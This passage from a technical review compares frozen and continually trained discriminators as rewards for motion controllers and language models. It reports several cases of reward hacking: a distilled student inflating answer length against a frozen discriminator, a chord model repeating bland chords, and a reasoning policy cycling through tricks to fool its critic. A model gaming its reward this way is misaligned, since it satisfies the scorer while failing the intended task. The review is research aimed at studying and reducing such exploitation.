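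Part of SMP's lead may come from tuning. Mu and colleagues chose SMP's reward weights separately for each task, and on dodgeball they gave the motion reward twice the weight of the task reward. AMP used equal weights for every task. SMP's larger model also made training slower. One policy took 11.5 hours to train with SMP and 6.2 hours with AMP.

On the six single clips, SMP's average tracking error was 0.046 metres, again equal to AMP's. The table shows how altering parts of the reward changed the error on four of these clips. A dash means no test was run.

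| Version | Run | Spin kick | Cartwheel | Backflip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SMP | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.069 |
| One random noise level | 0.062 | – | 0.058 | 0.195 |
| No division by the running average | – | 0.073 | 0.177 | 0.279 |
| Lighter noise (levels 15, 8 and 1) | 0.068 | – | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Heavier noise (levels 43, 36 and 29) | 0.059 | – | 0.172 | 0.064 |

Using a single random noise level made no difference to running but nearly tripled the error on the backflip, where characters tended to stand still or fall backwards. Without the division by the running average, errors on the cartwheel and backflip were about four times as large and varied widely between runs. Each run used a separately trained diffusion model, so the full version's consistent results do not depend on one particular model.

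The choice of noise levels mattered less. Lighter noise did about as well as the default, and heavier noise did badly only on the cartwheel. These results do not confirm the argument that heavy noise is needed far from the recordings. Mu and colleagues point out that imitating one clip requires little exploration, so heavy noise might help only on harder tasks, but they did not compare noise levels on those tasks.

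SMILING, a related method from Wu, Chen and colleagues' *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (2025), also trains controllers with diffusion models, but needs new diffusion models for each task. Mu and colleagues measured an average tracking error of 0.092 for SMILING, twice SMP's. They list it among the methods that use one random noise level, which may explain part of the gap. This cannot explain the whole gap, because SMILING's error on running was 0.115, while SMP's with one random level was 0.062.

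### Why SMP copes better with single clips

Scarce data, which Diwan and colleagues blamed for NEAR's single-clip results, can be only part of the reason, because SMP also learned from single clips and did about as well as AMP. For the target-speed task, three short clips totaling three seconds were enough for SMP.

The difference between NEAR and SMP is also smaller than it looks in their tables. The raw errors are not comparable, because AMP's error on a spin kick was 0.58 in one study and 0.049 in the other. Relative to AMP, NEAR's error on the spin kick was 34% higher and SMP's was 20% higher. The difference was larger for walking from a single clip, where NEAR's error was 61% higher than AMP's and SMP's was 7% higher, although the two studies used different styles of walking.

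Several design differences could explain the remaining gap. SMP adds noise to the agent's motion, which makes the model's input more like its training data. It also computes its reward from the quantity that the model was trained to predict. NEAR's training fits only the gradient of the energy, so the energy itself can be wrong when a region that the network has learned poorly separates two movements. Finally, SMP evaluates ten frames at a time, whereas NEAR evaluates two states, which may be too few to tell a phase of a kick from a similar pose in another movement.

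NEAR's reward also changes whenever the noise level switches or the agent's recent average rises. In SMP's ablations, a less steady reward led characters to stand still instead of completing a backflip, and NEAR's slow mummy walkers may have failed in a similar way. An agent that already earns a moderate reward by standing needs a consistent reward to discover that the full movement earns more. Neither study tested the effect of each difference between the two methods separately.

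### Separating the type of model from freezing

AMP-Frozen and SMP both use frozen models, but AMP-Frozen failed while SMP matched co-trained AMP. The two also use different types of model. The table groups the methods by model type and by whether the model is frozen, and gives average style accuracy and average tracking error where the benchmark provides them.

| Model | Co-trained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
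| Classifier | AMP: 0.962 and 0.046 m | AMP-Frozen: 0.205 and 0.246 m |
| Diffusion model | Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning: not in the benchmark | SMP: 0.962 and 0.046 m |

*Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2024) belongs to a group of methods that, according to Mu and colleagues, replace GAIL's discriminator with a diffusion model but keep training it against the agent. It was tested on other tasks, so it has no comparable scores, and the table cannot show how much a diffusion model would improve on a classifier when each is trained against the agent.

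The right-hand column shows that a reward can be frozen without failing. It does not show that diffusion models are safer to freeze than classifiers, because the two frozen networks also learned from different data. AMP's discriminators learned from the recordings and from one policy's mistakes, and in the style tests each used recordings of a single style. SMP's model learned from recordings of 100 styles with artificial noise added, and from no policy's behaviour. The noise spread its training examples in every direction around the recordings.

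The benchmark does not include two experiments that would test whether AMP-Frozen fails because of its negative examples or because it uses a classifier. The first would freeze the diffusion model from a finished adversarial run and train a new policy on it. If that policy failed as badly as AMP-Frozen, the negative examples would be the cause. The second would train a classifier to separate recordings from copies with many levels of noise added, then freeze it and train a policy on it.

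NEAR gives a further reason for caution, because it also derives its reward from a frozen denoising model trained only on recordings, but did worse than AMP on four of six motions. Much of SMP's success evidently depends on how it computes the reward, since removing one normalisation step raised its backflip error above AMP-Frozen's 0.272.

### Faults that SMP and later work report

Mu and colleagues report that policies trained with SMP are prone to mode collapse, reproducing only a few of the skills in the recordings. Large datasets make this worse. The collapse occurs because the agent is rewarded for resembling the expert's data but not for covering the full range of it. Measuring tracking error against a single clip would not reveal the problem.

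In August 2026, *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* raised a different objection to SMP, whose reward measures whether a movement looks natural but not whether it suits the situation. A natural walk gets the same reward whether the target is near or far, although running would be more useful when it is far. The paper keeps the diffusion model frozen and trains a small adapter network to correct its noise estimates. The adapter learns from recordings, with more weight on those that suit the agent's current situation. Another network learns from the agent's better-than-average attempts which recordings suit a situation.

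The paper also compares AMP and SMP in new tests that all use the same recordings of human locomotion. The table gives task returns from three training runs.

| Task | AMP | SMP | SMP with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target location | 408 ± 1 | 376 ± 31 | 437 ± 5 |
| Steering | 299 ± 12 | 496 ± 10 | 512 ± 8 |
| Following a path | 184 ± 1 | 252 ± 1 | 268 ± 1 |
| Dodgeball | 424 ± 2 | 447 ± 6 | 471 ± 3 |
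| Dribbling a ball | 319 ± 10 | 458 ± 5 | 466 ± 2 |

SMP did better than AMP on four of the five tasks, which independently supports Mu and colleagues' results. AMP did better on target location, where SMP's results also varied more. On dodgeball the gap nearly disappeared, probably because the balls were slower, at 12–15 metres per second instead of 20–25. The tests did not measure how natural the motion was, so they cannot show whether either method achieved its return through unnatural movements.

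The adapter raised SMP's return on every task, but the reason is less certain. On dodgeball, an adapter that weighted all recordings equally already scored 464. That adapter contains no information about which recordings suit a situation, so most of the gain on dodgeball must come from training an additional network, or from chance. The same kind of adapter helped AMP more, raising its scores to 467 on target location and 302 on path following, both higher than SMP's scores with its adapter.

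A month later, *LYRIC* (Han, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen SMP model to train characters to pick up and carry objects according to written instructions. The model evaluates a short window of the character's body motion and receives no information about the object. A character that mimed lifting a box could therefore earn the full motion reward while the box stayed on the floor. *LYRIC* relies on separate rewards for moving the object along a planned path, keeping a good grip and putting it down in the right place.

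This blind spot comes from the choice of inputs, not from SMP itself. For their own box-carrying task, Mu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the motion of the character and the box together. They also capped the motion reward at the task reward, or at 0.3 when the task reward was below 0.3, so natural movement alone earned little. The characters succeeded in 99.7% of attempts. The cap was meant for recordings with inaccurate contact between hands and box, but it also limits what an agent can gain by exploiting the motion reward.

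The comparisons between AMP, NEAR and SMP omit behavioural cloning because motion capture records no expert actions to copy, so they cannot show whether a frozen reward does better than this naive form of imitation.

Han and colleagues obtained the missing actions by training a controller to reproduce the recordings in simulation and saving the actions from its successful attempts. They then cloned those actions. In their illustrated examples, the cloned controller made small errors that built up until the character lost its balance or its hold on the object. Further training with SMP and the other rewards corrected this. Throughout that training, they kept the cloned network's original weights fixed, added only limited adjustments to them, and penalised departures from the clone's behaviour. Cloned policies had often collapsed during further training with GAIL without such restraints, so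 the restraints may have contributed as much to the improvement as the frozen reward did.

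## Frozen and co-trained discriminators for language models

The frozen rewards described so far scored physical movement, but researchers also use discriminators to train language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For these models, the counterpart of behavioural cloning is supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to predict each next token of an expert's recorded answers. Fine-tuning has the same weakness as cloning, because the model trains on the expert's text but in use continues its own, including any mistakes.

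### A discriminator for a teacher's answers

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. OpenAI releases only this model's text, so the students were trained on about 200,000 of its answers without its token probabilities.

Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) closely follows GAIL. The teacher is the expert, the student is the policy, and the prompt is the state. The action is a complete answer, so every episode has a single step.

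The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output, which gives one score D to a whole answer. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and minimises

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss is 0.69 if both answers score the same and 0.13 if the teacher's scores 2 points higher.

The student's reward is D itself. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Because of the division, scores of 1.00 and 1.01 have the same effect as scores of 1 and 2, so even a slight bias in the discriminator can steer the student.

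Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derived the best possible score under this loss:

D = log(p_teacher / p_student) + c

The constant c depends only on the prompt, so GRPO's subtraction removes it. The remaining term is the same log ratio as in the neutral reward formula, so the score becomes outdated as the student changes.

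### Freezing the discriminator

Ye and colleagues compared GAD with a frozen discriminator, which they prepared in three steps.

1. They fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers for one epoch, which is one pass through the data.
2. They stopped updating the student and trained the discriminator for two epochs to separate its answers from the teacher's.
3. They froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores.

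In GAD, the student and discriminator instead trained side by side for one epoch of preparation and two epochs of adversarial training.

With the frozen discriminator, exploitation appeared after around 300 training steps. The student's answers grew to up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average of 329 on the main test set. Ye and colleagues saw no such growth with the co-trained discriminator.

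The frozen discriminator must have given long answers higher scores, probably because its training included few examples of rambling. The survival bias in GAIL's reward formula can't explain the long answers, because a longer answer does not collect more rewards. Fine-tuned students write answers of about the teacher's length, so training did little to teach the discriminator that a 1,300-token answer is unlike the teacher's. If the teacher's answers were also slightly more detailed than the students', the discriminator could have learned to favour detail without learning that an answer can be too long.

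AMP-Frozen trained a new policy from scratch, so its discriminator faced unfamiliar behaviour from the start. Here, the student began as the policy that had supplied the discriminator's negative examples, so the scores should have been most reliable at the beginning. The delay of about 300 steps suggests that the student gradually moved away from the answers the discriminator could judge. Starting from a familiar policy therefore did not make the frozen discriminator safe.

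The evidence for exploitation is the length of the answers. Ye and colleagues give no quality scores for the student trained with the frozen discriminator, so it is unclear whether that student ended up worse than one trained with plain fine-tuning, or whether stopping before step 300 would have produced a better one. Freezing was also not the only difference between the two discriminators, since the frozen one had been trained against a single fixed student and the other was trained against a changing one.

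### GAD and supervised fine-tuning

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a student with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote a reference answer to each prompt and graded the student's answer against it. A score of 50 means GPT-4o rated the two answers equally. "Preparation" is the first epoch, before adversarial training.

| Version | Main test set | Three other test sets | Average tokens, main test set |
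|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.7 | 49.8 | 329 |
| Student before distillation | 48.7 | 48.3 | 345 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.2 | 48.3 | 320 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 | 414 |
| GAD without preparing the student | 49.7 | 49.7 | – |
| GAD without preparing the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 | – |

Ye and colleagues trained five students with this teacher, and GAD beat fine-tuning on all four test sets for each student. Human judges also chose GAD's answer more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

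GAD performed slightly worse than fine-tuning when it started with a fine-tuned student and a discriminator that had not been pretrained. Cloned robot policies also got worse when adversarial training began, often by far more. Pretraining the discriminator was therefore useful in GAD, as long as the discriminator continued to be trained afterward.

The choice of loss also mattered. When Ye and colleagues replaced the pairwise loss with the ordinary classification loss that GAIL uses, a smaller student's score on the main test set fell from 48.9 to 47.9, compared with 47.5 for fine-tuning. A discriminator larger than the student did not help.

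Some signs of a bias towards length remained with the co-trained discriminator. On the main test set, GAD's answers were 26% longer than the teacher's and 20% longer than the original student's. Ye and colleagues chose the best-scoring checkpoint (a saved version of the student) among those with acceptable answer lengths, so the results exclude any checkpoint with very long answers. GPT-4o was also told to consider the level of detail, so some of the higher score may reflect length.

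### Keeping older answers in the discriminator's training

If the student stops making a certain mistake, examples of it disappear from the newest data, and a co-trained discriminator may no longer penalise the mistake if the student makes it again. To reduce this risk, Ma and colleagues store 4,096 recent pairs of teacher and student answers and draw half of each discriminator batch from this pool. The student still trains only on its new answers.

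They illustrate the effect with the same proportions as the two-action example. The teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the current student does the reverse. The best discriminator scores A higher than B by

log(0.8 / 0.2) − log(0.2 / 0.8) = 2.77

Suppose half of the negative examples come from earlier students that gave each answer equally often. A then makes up 35% of the negatives and B 65%, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. The reward is still higher for A but changes less in response to the student's latest shift towards B.

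Ma and colleagues tested this change with GPT-5 Chat's answers and three language models as judges. The table gives average scores over four test sets. A score of 50 again means equal to the reference.

| Student | Judge | Before distillation | Fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
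| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

GAD again did better than fine-tuning, but one judge gave the two almost equal scores for the Qwen student. Adding older answers improved the scores by another 1 to 2 points. The six rows are not independent, because the judges graded the same answers.

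In one run, Ma and colleagues also measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's. With ordinary GAD, this accuracy averaged 89%, so the student remained easy to recognise. It fell below 50% six times in 748 updates, with a minimum of 41%. Successful imitation alone would not push accuracy below 50%, so these dips may be brief exploitation followed by correction, or chance variation in small samples. With older answers in the training data, accuracy fell below 50% only once, to 46%.

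The theoretical argument for the pool is weaker than the experimental results. The student's older answers make the discriminator's estimates steadier but bias them, because the student no longer answers that way. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool reduces overall error if it steadies the estimates more than it biases them, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They did not test a frozen discriminator.

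### A fixed reward for live accompaniment

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to accompany a melody in real time, choosing each chord without knowing the next note. The model is the same kind of network as a language model, but its tokens stand for notes and chords.

The model was first trained by supervised learning on existing songs, then by reinforcement learning with a fixed reward for chords that fit the melody. One part of the reward measured how similar a melody and a chord sequence were in a learned representation. The other was a classifier that estimated whether the two came from the same song. The classifier's negative examples were real melodies paired with the wrong chords, so none had chords that fit the melody but were dull.

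The model exploited this gap by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost anything. It did so despite a bonus for random choices, a penalty for departing from a reference model, and a penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row, which it could avoid entirely by alternating between two chords.

Wu and colleagues then added a co-trained discriminator that sees only the chords and judges whether they come from a real song. The model received −log(1 − D), as in GAIL, added to the fixed reward. The table shows the effect on harmony, the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the current chord, and on diversity, an estimate of the number of distinct patterns across all the chord sequences.

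| Training | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unfamiliar dataset | Diversity, unfamiliar dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| With fixed reward | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| With fixed reward and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Supervised training gave the most varied chords, but they often clashed with the melody. On the unfamiliar dataset, its chords were more varied than those in the original songs, so more diversity is not always better. The gain in diversity from the discriminator held across three training runs and with a second reinforcement learning algorithm.

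Twelve experienced musicians also played with three of the systems. They rated the one with the discriminator significantly higher than ReaLchords, an earlier system with a fixed reward, for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept returning to "the same two chords". Supervised learning was at least as good as the system with the discriminator in one simulated test, where the melody came from another model trained to adapt to its partner.

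This discriminator was frozen for most of the training. During the first 200 policy updates, it trained once every five updates. After that, it trained only when the average reward it had recently given the model exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. This happened 27 times in the remaining 800 updates. A discriminator may therefore need only occasional corrections, if they come when the model has started to earn high rewards. Wu and colleagues introduced this rule because a discriminator that learns too quickly leaves the model without useful guidance. They did not compare it with a discriminator that stayed frozen throughout.

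The discriminator did not stop every kind of exploitation. When Wu and colleagues removed all the rule-based penalties, the model produced invalid sequences in which a chord could continue without having started properly. Restoring the penalty for invalid output was enough to fix this. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony to 0.456. Letting the discriminator see the melody also reduced both measures, perhaps because it could then memorise particular songs, as the image discriminators had memorised demonstrations.

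### A critic that reasons about expert answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses adversarial training to teach language models to reason. Models usually learn to reason on problems whose answers a program can check. The paper's method, RARO, needs only expert answers, so it can also be used for tasks such as writing poetry.

A single language model serves as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and gives an answer. The critic compares this answer with the expert's, both unlabeled, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. On mathematics problems, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward when the chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

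The table compares RARO with supervised fine-tuning on the same expert answers. In Countdown, the model must write an expression that combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of math problems. The poetry figures show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the original.

| Task | Model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
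| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath | 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO's advantage depends partly on how many tokens it can use to reason. On Countdown, RARO scored 33.1% when limited to 256 tokens, below the fine-tuned model's 40.7%, and matched that model at 512 tokens. The fine-tuned model had learned only the final answers, and its score was the same at every token limit.

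Updating the critic was not enough to keep training stable. In a version that trained the critic only on the newest answers, its reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues think the policy was cycling through a set of tricks, returning to each one once the critic could no longer detect it. Eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie, so every answer received a reward of 0.6 and the policy had no signal to learn from. This version scored 35.4% on DeepMath, about the same as fine-tuning.

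The full method prevents the collapse by drawing half of the critic's examples from a store of all past answers. Ma and colleagues' pool covers only about 16 training steps, so it would not protect against a trick the student last used long before that. Even with the full store, the rewards oscillated on poetry, although the poems improved overall.

*Escaping the Verifier* does not test training against a frozen critic. Cai and colleagues suggest pretraining the critic in future work to speed up learning, since RARO needs more steps than training with an answer checker.

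The critic was still useful after training, when it no longer changed. The policy writes several answers to a problem, and the critic chooses among them in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The critic judges only answers from the policy it trained with, and the policy is not trained on the results, so it cannot learn to exploit the critic's weaknesses. *ASE* had also made a frozen discriminator useful by limiting what the agent could do, though its high-level policy still learned from the reward.

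### Further evidence from 2026

Other recent work mostly favours updating the reward. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a discriminator learned from demonstrations had a weakness related to answer length, and refitting it during training suppressed exploitation of that weakness. In video generation, *CoRe* (2026) found that the difference between the scores of generated and real videos grew under a fixed reward but stayed near zero when the reward model kept training.

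*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator with an answer checker. The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps, then alongside the language model. Its score counts only if the answer passes the check, so an incorrect answer earns nothing for resembling a person's. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass, so it learns to distinguish correct answers written by the model from those written by people, rather than to judge correctness. This version also keeps a store of old answers to guard against forgetting.

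The clearest result in favour of freezing comes from outside language models and imitation learning. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) trained a reward model on rewards observed early in training, then froze it. The frozen model was sufficient in tasks where it already captured the true reward, but led to exploitation in a task where it did not. Updating the model would not have helped, because the observed rewards included a bonus for exploitation, which the model would have learned to predict. A co-trained discriminator avoids this problem because it learns from the expert's examples instead of observed rewards.
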